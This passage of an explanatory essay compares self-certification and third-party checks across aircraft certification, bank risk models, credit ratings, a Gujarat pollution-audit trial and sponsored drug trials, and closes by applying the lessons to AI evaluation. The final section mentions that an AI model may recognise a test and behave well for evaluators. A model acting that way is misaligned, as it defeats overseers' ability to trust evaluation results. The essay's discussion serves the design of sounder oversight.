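The figure leaves out both crashes because they involved foreign airlines. It also reflects the work of pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers. Most of the aircraft in those years had designs approved by the FAA before the company-run system began. The 787 and the 737 MAX are better evidence, since Boeing developed both under that system. The FAA grounded the 787 for more than three months in 2013 after two battery incidents, and the MAX after the two crashes. But two models are too few to show that the older system would have done better, and the committee did not investigate delegation at other manufacturers.

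The staffing argument is stronger. An office with 24 engineers could not have done the work of 1,500 representatives, and hiring enough people with the right knowledge would have taken years. But a staff shortage doesn't explain why Boeing had to choose and supervise the representatives itself. Nor does it explain why the FAA gave up two safety analyses it had planned to approve, since keeping those would have taken far fewer people.

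The FAA's existing staff might also have caught the problem if they had known more. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities commissioned by the FAA, thought that fully informed FAA specialists would probably have asked for an "issue paper", a document that examines an unusual feature. The paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise or lower the nose. The MAX had 88 issue papers, but none was specifically about MCAS.

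In February 2017, a month before the FAA approved the MAX, unions representing FAA staff wrote that expecting a company to always judge its own compliance correctly, despite a large financial incentive, "contradicts human nature".

### What Congress changed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each person a large manufacturer chooses as a representative. Companies may not interfere with representatives' work, and representatives can speak directly to the FAA. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must also check the assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates approval of a critical design feature.

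These rules would have required Boeing to describe MCAS fully and the FAA to examine the four-second reaction time, but Boeing still pays the representatives.

The assumption about reaction times could also be hard to check independently. That same month, a Senate Commerce Committee investigation found that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure. The FAA was running those tests to decide whether the MAX could fly again.

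In February 2021 the Department of Transportation's inspector general, who audits the FAA, found that the structure of Boeing's certification unit did not ensure that its staff were independent enough. The FAA agreed to all 14 of the audit's recommendations. The inspector general still lists two as open, both directly related to what happened with MCAS. One would update the rule on adding new technology to an old design, and the other would tighten procedures in the office that let Boeing take MCAS out of the manual.

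The act also created an expert panel to review how manufacturers use delegated authority. One member testified to the Senate Commerce Committee that the panel visited six Boeing locations and read thousands of survey responses. The panel's conclusions were unanimous, but readers can't check all the evidence because the members signed non-disclosure agreements and left the protected data out of their report.

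In February 2024, more than three years after the act, the panel reported that Boeing employees who check its planes still doubted whether they could raise problems without retaliation (summarised in Koenig, 2024). Managers' conflicts of interest contributed to this fear, according to the panel's report as quoted in ABC17 News' *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety 'gaps,' fear of retaliation*. The panel credited Boeing with making interference harder by reorganising its certification unit, but found that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and furloughs. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them for Boeing, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

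### The powers Boeing lost and got back

An FAA type certificate approves a design, such as the MAX with MCAS, while an airworthiness certificate approves one finished plane after inspectors check that the factory built it correctly. The FAA took back Boeing's power to issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, but neither step ended delegation in design approval.

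In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. By then the FAA itself had been issuing the airworthiness certificates for all new MAX planes for more than four years, so it had certified this one. An independent inspector who sees a plane only once it is finished can easily miss a fault hidden behind a wall.

From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA alternated weeks issuing the certificates. In July 2026 the FAA gave Boeing full authority again for both models because the two sides were reaching similar findings (Funk, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, 2026). FAA inspectors will still oversee the factories, and the agency says they can now spend more time looking for defects earlier in production. The Alaska Airlines case suggests this may be a better use of their time.

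The alternating weeks were a useful test, since few regulators compare an insider's judgments with their own in this way. But Boeing knew which weeks were its own and that the FAA was watching. It would also be hard to tell from the comparison whether Boeing was missing rare defects. Suppose one plane in 500 has a serious fault that a careful inspector would catch, and each side checks 250 planes. There is about a 61% chance that none of the FAA's planes has such a fault. If so, the FAA's findings would match Boeing's even if Boeing's inspectors missed every fault on their own planes.

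The comparison is of little use for judging the design failure that killed 346 people. The 737 MAX 10 is a more relevant test. The FAA certified it in October 2026 after years of delay, and its approval triggers new safety requirements across the MAX fleet, as Ryan reported in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (2026). The delay is some evidence that the FAA has become less willing to work to Boeing's schedule, although a slow review isn't necessarily thorough.

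A few more years without a crash would be weak evidence that the reforms had worked, because even a badly flawed approval system can go a long time without a fatal accident. The FAA could get better evidence by repeating Boeing's 2016 survey with the same questions and publishing the response rate. If the share of representatives who perceived undue pressure had fallen well below 39%, that would suggest the new protections were working. The FAA could also publish how many concerns representatives have brought to it directly since 2020, and how many of those led to a design change.

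## Banks that measure their own risk and issuers that pay for their ratings

Bank supervisors, like the FAA, let the firms they oversee do much of the technical work. A large bank may estimate how risky its own loans are, and those estimates help determine how much of its funding must come from shareholders. Outsiders can check these estimates far more easily than an aircraft maker's safety analysis, because loan defaults are much more common than airliner crashes.

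### What a lower estimate is worth

Most of the money a bank lends is borrowed from depositors and others. The rest is its capital, which belongs to its shareholders and absorbs losses first. A bank that has lent 100 with capital of 8 can lose 8 before its depositors, or the government that insures them, lose anything. Deposit insurance and the hope of a bailout shift some losses to other people, so banks tend to want less capital than would be good for everyone else. Regulators therefore set a minimum.

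Under Basel I, an international agreement of 1988, a bank multiplied each loan by a fixed risk weight and needed capital of at least 8% of the total. Ordinary company loans had a weight of 100%, so a loan of 100 required capital of 8 whether the company was thriving or struggling. This gave banks a reason to lend to struggling companies, which would pay more interest. Basel II, which took effect in 2007, let large banks calculate the weights with their own models. The main input is the probability that the borrower will default within a year. If the bank's model halves the loan's weight to 50%, the bank needs capital of only 4.

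If the loan earns a profit of 0.8 a year, the return is 10% on capital of 8 but 20% on capital of 4, ignoring interest on the extra 4 the bank must then borrow.

In 2017 the Basel Committee, the group of regulators that negotiates these agreements, added a rule that a bank's total weighted lending must be at least 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. If the loan of 100 were the bank's only one, this floor would raise the required capital from 4 to 5.8.

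### German banks' estimates and what happened to the loans

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compared German banks' estimates with actual defaults from 2008 to 2012, using the central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks had applied to use their own models, but those 45 made about half of the loans.

Supervisors had to approve each model before it could affect a bank's required capital, and the bank had to show that it had already used the model internally for at least three years. Approval took time, so for several years a bank's required capital depended on its models for some loans and on standard weights for others. The bank reported default estimates for both kinds, but a low estimate reduced required capital only for loans under an approved model.

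The banks put the average chance of default at 1.8% for loans under approved models and 2.6% for the rest. But the loans under approved models actually defaulted more often, at 2.1% to 3.0% a year compared with 1.9% to 2.6% for the others. The banks' estimates for loans under approved models were too low in all five years, through a recession and a recovery.

The two groups of loans might have gone to different kinds of company, so the researchers also looked at companies with a loan from one bank under an approved model and a loan from another under standard weights. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default in the next year. Estimates that affected capital requirements were 22–29% lower than those that did not.

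Behn and colleagues sorted the loans assessed with approved models into four equal-sized groups by the bank's own estimate of default risk. They then put the actual default rates into the regulators' formula to calculate how much capital the banks should have had.

| Bank's estimate of default within a year | Actual defaults compared with estimate | Capital required per €100, using estimates | Capital per €100, using actual defaults |
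|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 times as high | €1.9 | €6.1 |
| 0.1–0.4% | 4.5 times | €3.9 | €7.8 |
| 0.4–1.1% | 2.7 times | €6.7 | €9.4 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 times | €13.5 | €14.3 |

By this estimate, which covers lending without collateral, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more than the rules required. About 70% of the shortfall came from the loans they had rated safest, which are also the loans for which a small reduction in the estimated risk lowers the capital requirement most.

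Random errors would produce some of this pattern even if the banks had been honest, because the lowest estimates would tend to be too low. But the highest estimates would also tend to be too high, and in the German data even those were too low.

### Did the banks know?

The best evidence that the banks knew their risk estimates were too low is the interest they charged. Loans under approved models carried an average rate of 8.8%, compared with 7.9% for other loans, and the difference held between the two kinds of loan to the same company. A bank that believed its own low estimate would have had little reason to charge more. The German register doesn't record interest rates, so the researchers inferred them from repayments and companies' accounts, which they could do for only a small part of the sample.

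Banks that were short of capital gave lower default estimates for the same company than banks with plenty of capital, and the best-capitalised group did not underestimate defaults.

A more innocent explanation is the "winner's curse". If several banks honestly assess a company, the most optimistic one will probably offer the best terms and win its business. The register then records the most optimistic estimate, even though no bank deliberately lowered its estimate of the risk. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened, but it fits badly with the higher interest rates. Another possible explanation is that supervisors made banks keep using approved models that had gone out of date, while loan officers could change interest rates at any time. The researchers tested this by looking at a version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the inputs themselves. If rigid rules were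 the problem, the gap between the risk weights and the actual losses should have been narrower under this version, but it was wider.

The error in the banks' estimates was larger for loans made in the year after the reform than for those made in the year before. The banks did not cheat crudely by cutting an estimate as soon as a loan moved under an approved model, which a supervisor would have noticed. Models depend partly on soft information, such as a loan officer's view of a company's management, so a loan officer who now has a reason to overlook bad news can produce a low estimate without anyone changing the model. This resembles the unconscious bias that Moore and colleagues found in auditors more than it resembles Cruise's false report.

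Supervisors also had a harder task than the totals suggest. Many banks had more than 100 models, with thousands of parameters between them. Supervisors examined the models one at a time, and each model had too few defaults for them to be sure that anything was wrong. They also did not see the interest rates.

### Banks that lent to the same borrower

In the United States, several banks often share one large loan. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) used confidential data on 14,870 such loans between 2010 and 2013. It compared the default estimates reported by fifteen very large banks with the median estimate for the same loan in the same quarter.

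Some banks' estimates of default risk were consistently below the median, and these tended to be the banks with the least capital. The gap between the estimates of a bank with little capital and a bank with a lot could reach one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted size of a typical loan by about a third. The median estimate across all these loans was 0.7%.

Plosser and Santos tested whether banks with little capital are simply bolder and see less danger everywhere. They followed the same banks over time and found that a bank's estimates still moved with its capital. The effect was stronger for private companies, about which outsiders know less. Estimates from banks with little capital also explained the interest rates on the loans those banks arranged less well, as though the banks had left out something they considered when setting the rates.

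This evidence is weaker than the German evidence in one respect, because it shows that banks disagreed but not which was right. An average of only 2.4 banks reported on each loan, so the median is a weak benchmark. Some banks were also still in a trial period in which their models did not yet determine their capital. In *Banking on Disagreement*, Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues studied similar data and traced differences between estimates partly to the banks' models and private information, as well as to their incentives.

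### Trading losses when capital is short

Banks also estimate the risk of the shares, bonds and currencies they trade. The usual measure is value at risk, a loss that the bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a bank that estimates its value at risk accurately should exceed it, or "breach" it, about 0.63 times a quarter. Breaches are a good test of whether a bank is measuring its risk correctly, because a bank that takes more risk should have a higher value at risk but breach it no more often.

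Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected 497 quarterly observations from figures that 16 large American, Canadian and European banks published between 2002 and 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 breaches a quarter, close to the expected number. But they averaged only 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, which suggests that they were overstating their risk, and 1.52 during the crisis of 2007 to 2009.

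When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much a figure varies, it had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter. The comparison accounts for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit all of them at once, but it can't fully rule out that the banks worst prepared for the crisis had both bad models and heavy losses.

The penalty for breaches provided another test. A bank with more than four breaches in the past year faces closer scrutiny from regulators and has to hold more capital against its trading. A bank with four breaches therefore has a strong reason to avoid another, while a bank with five already faces much of the penalty. Banks just over the threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just under it. Differences in the quality of their models seem unlikely to explain a gap that large.

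A bank that understates its risk slightly can easily escape the penalty. Suppose daily gains and losses follow a bell curve and a bank reports 12% less risk than it has. Its chance of a breach on any day is then 2% instead of 1%. Over 250 trading days, it still has about a 44% chance of having four breaches or fewer, which brings no penalty. A bank that reports its risk accurately has about an 11% chance of having five or more and being penalized anyway. Regulators could catch more banks that understate their risk by tightening the limit, but they would also penalize more banks that report it accurately.

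A bank may prefer to understate its risk even if it expects to be penalized, because doing so saves capital now, when capital is scarce, and the penalty comes later, when the bank may have recovered. In a crisis, many banks are short of capital at the same time, and supervisors most need accurate figures. Begley and colleagues found that the link between low capital and breaches was strongest in those periods.

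### Are fixed weights any better?

Defenders of internal models argue that a bank's estimates, even if imperfect, follow real risk better than a single weight for every company. The German data partly supports them. Approved models were better than the unapproved ones at distinguishing which borrowers would default. The last column of the table rises from €6.1 to €14.3, so the loans that banks called riskier really were riskier. A fixed requirement of €8 would have been too high for the safest group and far too low for the riskiest.

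A model that ranks borrowers correctly can still produce the wrong amount of capital, because that amount depends on the level of the estimates. Dividing every estimate by ten would leave the ranking unchanged. Measured against the last column, the banks' models were off by an average of €2.9 across the four groups and the fixed €8 by about €2.5. These errors are similar in size, but the fixed requirement was too high for some loans and too low for others, while the models' figures were too low for every group.

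A supervisor could not correct the banks' estimates by multiplying them all by the same number, because estimates for the safest loans needed to be multiplied by about 9 and those for the riskiest by only 1.2. If banks knew that their estimates would be scaled up, they could also understate them further.

The floor is a cruder correction, and its effect depends on a bank's mix of loans. If it applied to the safest group alone, it would raise required capital from €1.9 to €5.8, close to the €6.1 that the actual defaults warranted. But the floor applies to the whole bank. A bank that lent equal amounts to all four groups would need an average of €6.5 by its own estimates, which is already above €5.8. The floor would therefore have no effect, although the actual defaults warranted €9.4. It mainly restrains banks whose models give low figures for nearly all their loans. These include some of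 the banks that most underestimated their risk, since the German banks had lent most to the group they considered safest.

Another argument for the models is their effect on lending. Banks that adopted them increased their lending by about 9% relative to those that did not, and favoured companies with low risk estimates, as regulators had hoped. But the banks underestimated these companies' risk the most. Since only large banks could afford the models, they also took business from smaller ones. Behn and colleagues did not assess whether the extra lending was worth the loss of safety.

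### Where the floor stands in 2026

The European Union began phasing in the floor in January 2025. It is 55% in 2026 and should reach 72.5% in 2030, with some temporary exemptions lasting longer. At 55%, the single loan of 100 needs capital of 4.4. Britain plans to start at 60% on 1 January 2027 and reach 72.5% in 2030.

US regulators, by contrast, have proposed leaving out the floor, which American officials had fought to put into the international agreement, according to *US blows the floors off Basel III* (Risk.net). They made the proposal in March 2026, after their 2023 plan met what the law firm Debevoise (2026) calls a "significant backlash". Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, criticised such "downward deviations" from the agreement. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, rejected "blind adherence" to global standards. She told Congress on 1 December that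 she expected the Fed to approve the final rules by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman: Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year*).

The proposal would drop the floor, but it would also stop the largest banks from using their own models for credit risk. Regnology's *A decisive moment for U.S. capital framework* describes this as the proposal's most significant change. Regulators would set detailed standard weights instead, so removing the floor under the models would matter much less.

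According to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2026), the exception is trading risk, where a bank could still use its own models if supervisors approve them for each trading desk. The evidence from Begley and colleagues concerns this kind of model, so American regulators would be relying on approval and on counting breaches rather than on a floor, which might have helped.

### Why issuers pay for their own ratings

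In many countries, banks that don't use their own models can base the weight of a loan on a credit rating, an outside agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Only about 0.1% of the companies in the German study had a rating. Banks understated the risk of those companies less, perhaps because a supervisor could compare the banks' figures with the agency's. But the agencies also have a conflict of interest when the issuers they rate pay them.

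Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) give bonds grades that run from AAA, the safest, down to default. They once sold these ratings to investors. In the early 1970s both began to charge the issuer, the company or government that sells the bond, much as an auditor charges the company it audits. Ratings are hard to sell to investors because anyone who hears one can use it without paying. An issuer gains directly from a better rating because it can borrow at a lower rate.

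Issuers can also shop for ratings by asking several agencies for a preliminary view, hiring the most favourable and never publishing the others. This distorts ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies each assess a bond, and each is equally likely to be one grade too high, exactly right or one grade too low. If the issuer publishes only the highest rating, the published rating is too high about 70% of the time and too low about 4% of the time. The winner's curse among banks works the same way. An agency that keeps losing business also has a reason to relax its standards.

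### Before and after Standard & Poor's began charging issuers

Moody's started charging bond issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used this gap to measure how charging issuers affects ratings, by comparing both agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P switched, its ratings rose until the two no longer differed. A general improvement in the economy can't explain why S&P caught up, because it would have raised Moody's ratings of the same bonds too.

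S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. This cut the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

Ratings can rise without getting worse. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that, over the same period, agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults than agencies paid by investors. Where the issuer-paid agencies were more optimistic, the companies they rated went on to earn higher profits. The suggested explanation is that issuers share information with an agency they have hired that they would not share with one they haven't. On this view, S&P's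 ratings rose because it had learned favorable information about the issuers.

Both accounts may be partly right, since companies have more reason to share good news than bad. The information account explains the link to fees less well, unless the issuers that paid most also had the most to reveal. Either way, the effect on corporate bonds was small. Each issuer was one of many customers, so an agency that inflated one issuer's rating risked its reputation for little money.

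### The mortgage securities of 2007 and 2008

Mortgage securities changed that balance. A bank would pool thousands of home loans and sell claims on the repayments in layers. The bottom layer took the first losses, and the top layer lost money only if very many borrowers defaulted, so agencies rated it AAA even when the loans were of poor quality.

The rating depended heavily on how likely the agency thought borrowers were to default together. For example, a security might lose money only if two loans both default, and each loan might have a 10% chance of default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is 1%. If the loans would default only together, because both depend on the same house prices, it is 10%. An agency could choose an assumption that put the chance anywhere between those figures, and it had little experience of a nationwide fall in house prices to guide it.

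The official American inquiry into the financial crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. Former employees told the inquiry that Moody's put revenue and market share ahead of its reputation after it became a public company.

A failure this large could have come from a bad forecast that almost everyone shared, including banks that kept some of these securities, but there is evidence that money also mattered. According to a summary in the Review of Finance of research comparing ratings across types of bond, the agencies' errors most favored the types that earned them the most. In 2005 their revenue from complex products such as mortgage securities was 2.5 times their revenue from corporate bonds.

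A few large banks created many of the mortgage securities, so losing one as a client could hurt a rating agency. He, Qian and Strahan found that securities from large issuers later lost more value than similarly rated ones from small issuers. Jiang and colleagues cite this work as consistent with their own. The difference was concentrated in securities issued from 2004 to 2006, at the height of the boom. A shared mistake about house prices would not by itself explain why the agencies rated their biggest customers more generously. Investors seem to have suspected this to some extent, because they demanded higher yields on the large issuers' securities from the start.

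### What changed and who still pays

Congress responded in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act. The act required regulators to stop relying on ratings in their own rules, and required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to inspect each registered agency every year. Under SEC rules adopted in 2014, agencies must publish their record of defaults in a standard form, and analysts who rate a product may not help sell the agency's services. S&P agreed in 2015 to pay about $1.4 billion, and Moody's agreed in 2017 to pay about $864 million, to settle federal and state claims over their mortgage ratings.

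The issuer still chooses and pays the rating agency. In May 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign an agency to each new structured product, so that no issuer could pick its own. The final act required the SEC to study the idea first. The SEC published its study in 2012 but never set up such a system. An experiment in India that began at about the same time did assign pollution auditors to firms.

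Since 2013, the European Union has required issuers of structured products to hire two rating agencies. In the invented example with three agencies, an issuer would publish the best two ratings. A cautious investor who looked only at the lower of the two would see a rating that was too high 26% of the time and too low just as often, so the bias from ratings shopping would disappear. The bias would return if the issuer had more agencies to choose from, and the rule doesn't address agencies that soften their ratings to win business.

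### Supervised insiders and hired outsiders

Banks measured their own risk, but they could not dismiss their supervisors. Rating agencies were outsiders with no loans of their own at risk, but an issuer that disliked an agency's rating could hire a different one.

A bank that understates a borrower's risk to its supervisor still loses money if the borrower defaults, so it has a reason to work out the true risk for its own use. The German interest rates suggest that banks did so. Supervisors could therefore collect the interest rates banks charge and compare them with the reported estimates to look for understated risk. A rating agency has no loans to price, so it may never produce a second, more accurate estimate. Closer supervision can show whether an agency followed its own methods, but issuers will still be paying the agency when it revises them.

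## An experiment in India that changed who chose and paid the auditors

In 2009 the Indian state of Gujarat began a two-year trial in which some factories could no longer choose or pay their pollution auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues designed the trial with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The factories under the new rules were chosen at random, so the trial is better evidence about what happens when the auditee pays than a comparison of bond ratings before and after an agency began charging issuers.

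### Audits that cost less than the measurements

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board oversees about 20,000 plants. Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme has required plants likely to pollute heavily to commission a yearly audit. Each plant in this study had to hire a private firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent its report to the plant and the board.

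The written rules looked strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certificates every two years. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for an inaccurate report. The board also punished polluters when it had evidence against them. In the year before the trial, about one in ten of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once.

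Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost around 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping some measurements. The board thought the reports were useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Industry then sued to abolish the audits, arguing that the board wasn't following up on them, but lost.

### Four changes at once

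The trial covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put 233 under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund raised for the study. This covered the cost of measuring and left a small profit.
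- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which plants the colleges would visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

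The researchers scored each auditor by taking the difference between the auditor's reading and the college's for each pollutant, then dividing it by the standard deviation of the colleges' readings. They averaged the results for water and air separately, then averaged those two figures. A score of 0 meant that the auditor and the college agreed on average.

A 20% chance of a repeat measurement is a considerable deterrent to an auditor who invents results often. If the colleges pick visits independently and an auditor invents the results of ten, the colleges have about an 89% chance of checking at least one of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

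### What the auditors reported

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the repeat measurements | 56% | 62% |
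| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new system cut this by about 80%.

Under the old system, auditors reported airborne particle readings just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, for 73% of plants, but the colleges found only 19% of plants in that range. The pattern suggests that auditors chose readings that would let a plant pass without looking suspiciously clean. They also reported fewer very low readings than the colleges found, perhaps because inventing a narrow pass cost less than documenting a clean plant. The new system reduced this false reporting but did not end it. Auditors placed 39% of plants in the same range, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

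Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 of the 34 active in 2010. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new system than at one under the old system. The result therefore can't be due to more honest firms volunteering for the trial. A stricter version of this comparison, which used the repeat measurements, found a difference in the same direction but was too imprecise to be conclusive.

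These effects are much larger than the bias Moore and colleagues found in American auditors. But some auditors in Gujarat were probably selling made-up numbers, so the trial is mainly evidence about deliberate falsification. The gain from removing an unconscious bias could be much smaller.

### Cleaner plants, but only the dirtiest ones

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at those under the old one. The improvement was mostly in wastewater, and the small fall in air pollution was not statistically significant. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the difference to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine because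 the plants had long records of violations.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, at about 60% under the new system and 57% under the old. The plants that cut their pollution were the ones facing the harshest penalties. Plants only slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report, because the board threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases where its own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit. It did so in more than 70% of cases where the reading was above ten times the limit.

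The researchers estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive. The system also could not help when a plant filed no audit, and about three in ten plants in each group failed to file in a given year.

### Which of the changes worked?

Every plant under the new system got all of the changes, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed or prove that having plants pay their auditors was the whole problem. The new fee was almost twice the old price, so some auditors may have reported more accurate numbers partly because they could now afford to take measurements. The researchers doubt that higher pay alone would have achieved much, since nothing would have stopped an auditor from keeping the extra money without taking the measurements.

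They argue that the changes depend on each other. A plant that can still choose its auditor will look for a lenient one, even if the fee is fixed. A randomly assigned auditor can still take a bribe if nobody checks the results.

The experiment also provides some weaker evidence about individual parts of the new system. Under the new system, the pollution that auditors reported had been drifting down, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began. Nothing similar happened under the old system. Accuracy pay is the most likely cause, though the researchers also reassigned auditors to plants at that time.

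The repeat measurements may have worked even without the other changes. When the colleges began checking plants that still chose and paid their own auditors, audit firms with a recently checked client reported more accurately at such plants. The researchers call this evidence tentative, but it suggests that checking auditors' work could help where changing who pays them is politically impossible.

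### From a trial to state and national rules

Gujarat expanded the reforms across the state in 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* from J-PAL, a research network that includes the trial's authors. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither the plants nor officials can choose them. Plants pay a fixed cost, and according to the researchers' grant report on Grantome, the state also adopted central payment. A plant can therefore pay for its audit without controlling the auditor's fee.

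J-PAL gives no figures on whether audits stayed accurate after 2015. This matters because the trial lasted only two years, which gave people little time to find ways around the new rules. Duflo and colleagues warned that the people repeating the measurements might eventually collude with the auditors.

In August 2025 India issued national environmental audit rules that provide for registering auditors and assigning them at random. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* explains that the audits will supplement government inspections. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in the rules on transparency and on who holds authority could weaken the auditors' credibility.

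### Drug trials with a sponsor

Medicine has far more data on tests paid for by someone with a stake in the result, though none of it comes from an experiment that randomly assigned the funding. Drug companies pay for most trials of their own products. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies.

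Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the independent studies found that a product worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. The conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results 0.83 times as often as those of independent studies. The review rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Its estimate for harms was too imprecise to be useful.

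The sponsored studies didn't look worse on the usual checks of method, and they were better at blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. A reader who checked each study for technical faults would probably have missed the bias.

Drug companies might get better results in trials they fund simply because they test better drugs, or compare them with weak rivals. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, avoided this problem by comparing trials that tested the same combination of psychiatric drugs but had different funders. For example, the drug company Wyeth alone funded 14 trials comparing its antidepressant Effexor with Prozac. Effexor did better in 12, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

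Across the whole sample, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial. Most of the difference arose because trials that favoured the sponsor's drug were more likely to be published. The effect shrank after leading medical journals began in 2005 to require researchers to register trials in advance, which makes a missing result easier to notice. Other medical practices were changing too, so registration may not explain the whole decline.

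Later reviews have found smaller effects. In *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (2023), Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues drew on 2,725 trials and compared those that addressed similar questions. They found no significant overall link between commercial funding and the size of a treatment's effect. But where the funder was likely to have influenced the trial's design, conduct or reporting, the trials exaggerated the benefit by about 12%. They say this result needs confirmation. In *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, part of a larger project by an overlapping team, Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues report a preliminary estimate of 10% exaggeration for commercial funding itself.

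A study of heart treatments, *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates*, found no link between industry funding and results, but only 12% of its trials lacked industry funding, leaving few to compare with the rest. The evidence as a whole suggests that sponsors distort results less by funding a trial than by controlling how researchers run it and whether they publish it.

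### Could the same checks work on AI models?

A pollution reading is a number with a legal limit and a standard way to measure it. Some AI tests are similar, such as those that score a model on a fixed set of questions. Others depend on judgment, such as tests of whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Paying evaluators for accuracy would be risky in judgment-based tests, because they could earn the bonus by guessing what the second tester will conclude.

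Measurements are easier to repeat with AI in one respect, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the model that the first evaluator tested, whereas a plant's emissions vary from day to day. The second evaluator would also need the same settings and computing budget, which may have differed when OpenAI and Epoch AI tested o3. A regulator could also repeat some tests on every leading model, instead of on a random 20%, because there are few of them.

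However, a repeat measurement exposes a false result only if it can detect what the first tester missed or hid. Two evaluators who run the same incomplete set of tests will miss the same problems. A model may also recognise a test and behave well for both evaluators. Gujarat's plants could do something similar, because auditors arranged their visits in advance and a plant could run its pollution controls just for the day. The colleges could deal with that by visiting unannounced. An evaluator could test an AI model through an ordinary customer account, but the model might still recognise the test from the questions.

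Random assignment requires a supply of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, and more of them wanted to join the new system than it could use. But few organisations can test a frontier model for deception, and those that can have different specialities. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs. An evaluator inside an AI company would need that time.

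Current arrangements in AI include only some of the changes made in Gujarat. METR took no fee for investigating the Hugging Face intrusion, but OpenAI still decided what evidence to provide. The Gujarat trial doesn't show how much removing the fee helps when the developer still controls access, and the drug trials suggest that this control may matter more than the fee. Requiring a developer to list its planned safety tests before running them would address a different weakness, because outsiders could at least see which results it never published.

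## Laws and proposals that would separate the roles

Factories in the Gujarat trial could no longer choose or pay their auditors. The AI laws passed so far mostly let developers do both. Some require developers to give an outsider access, and several bills in the US Congress would go further.

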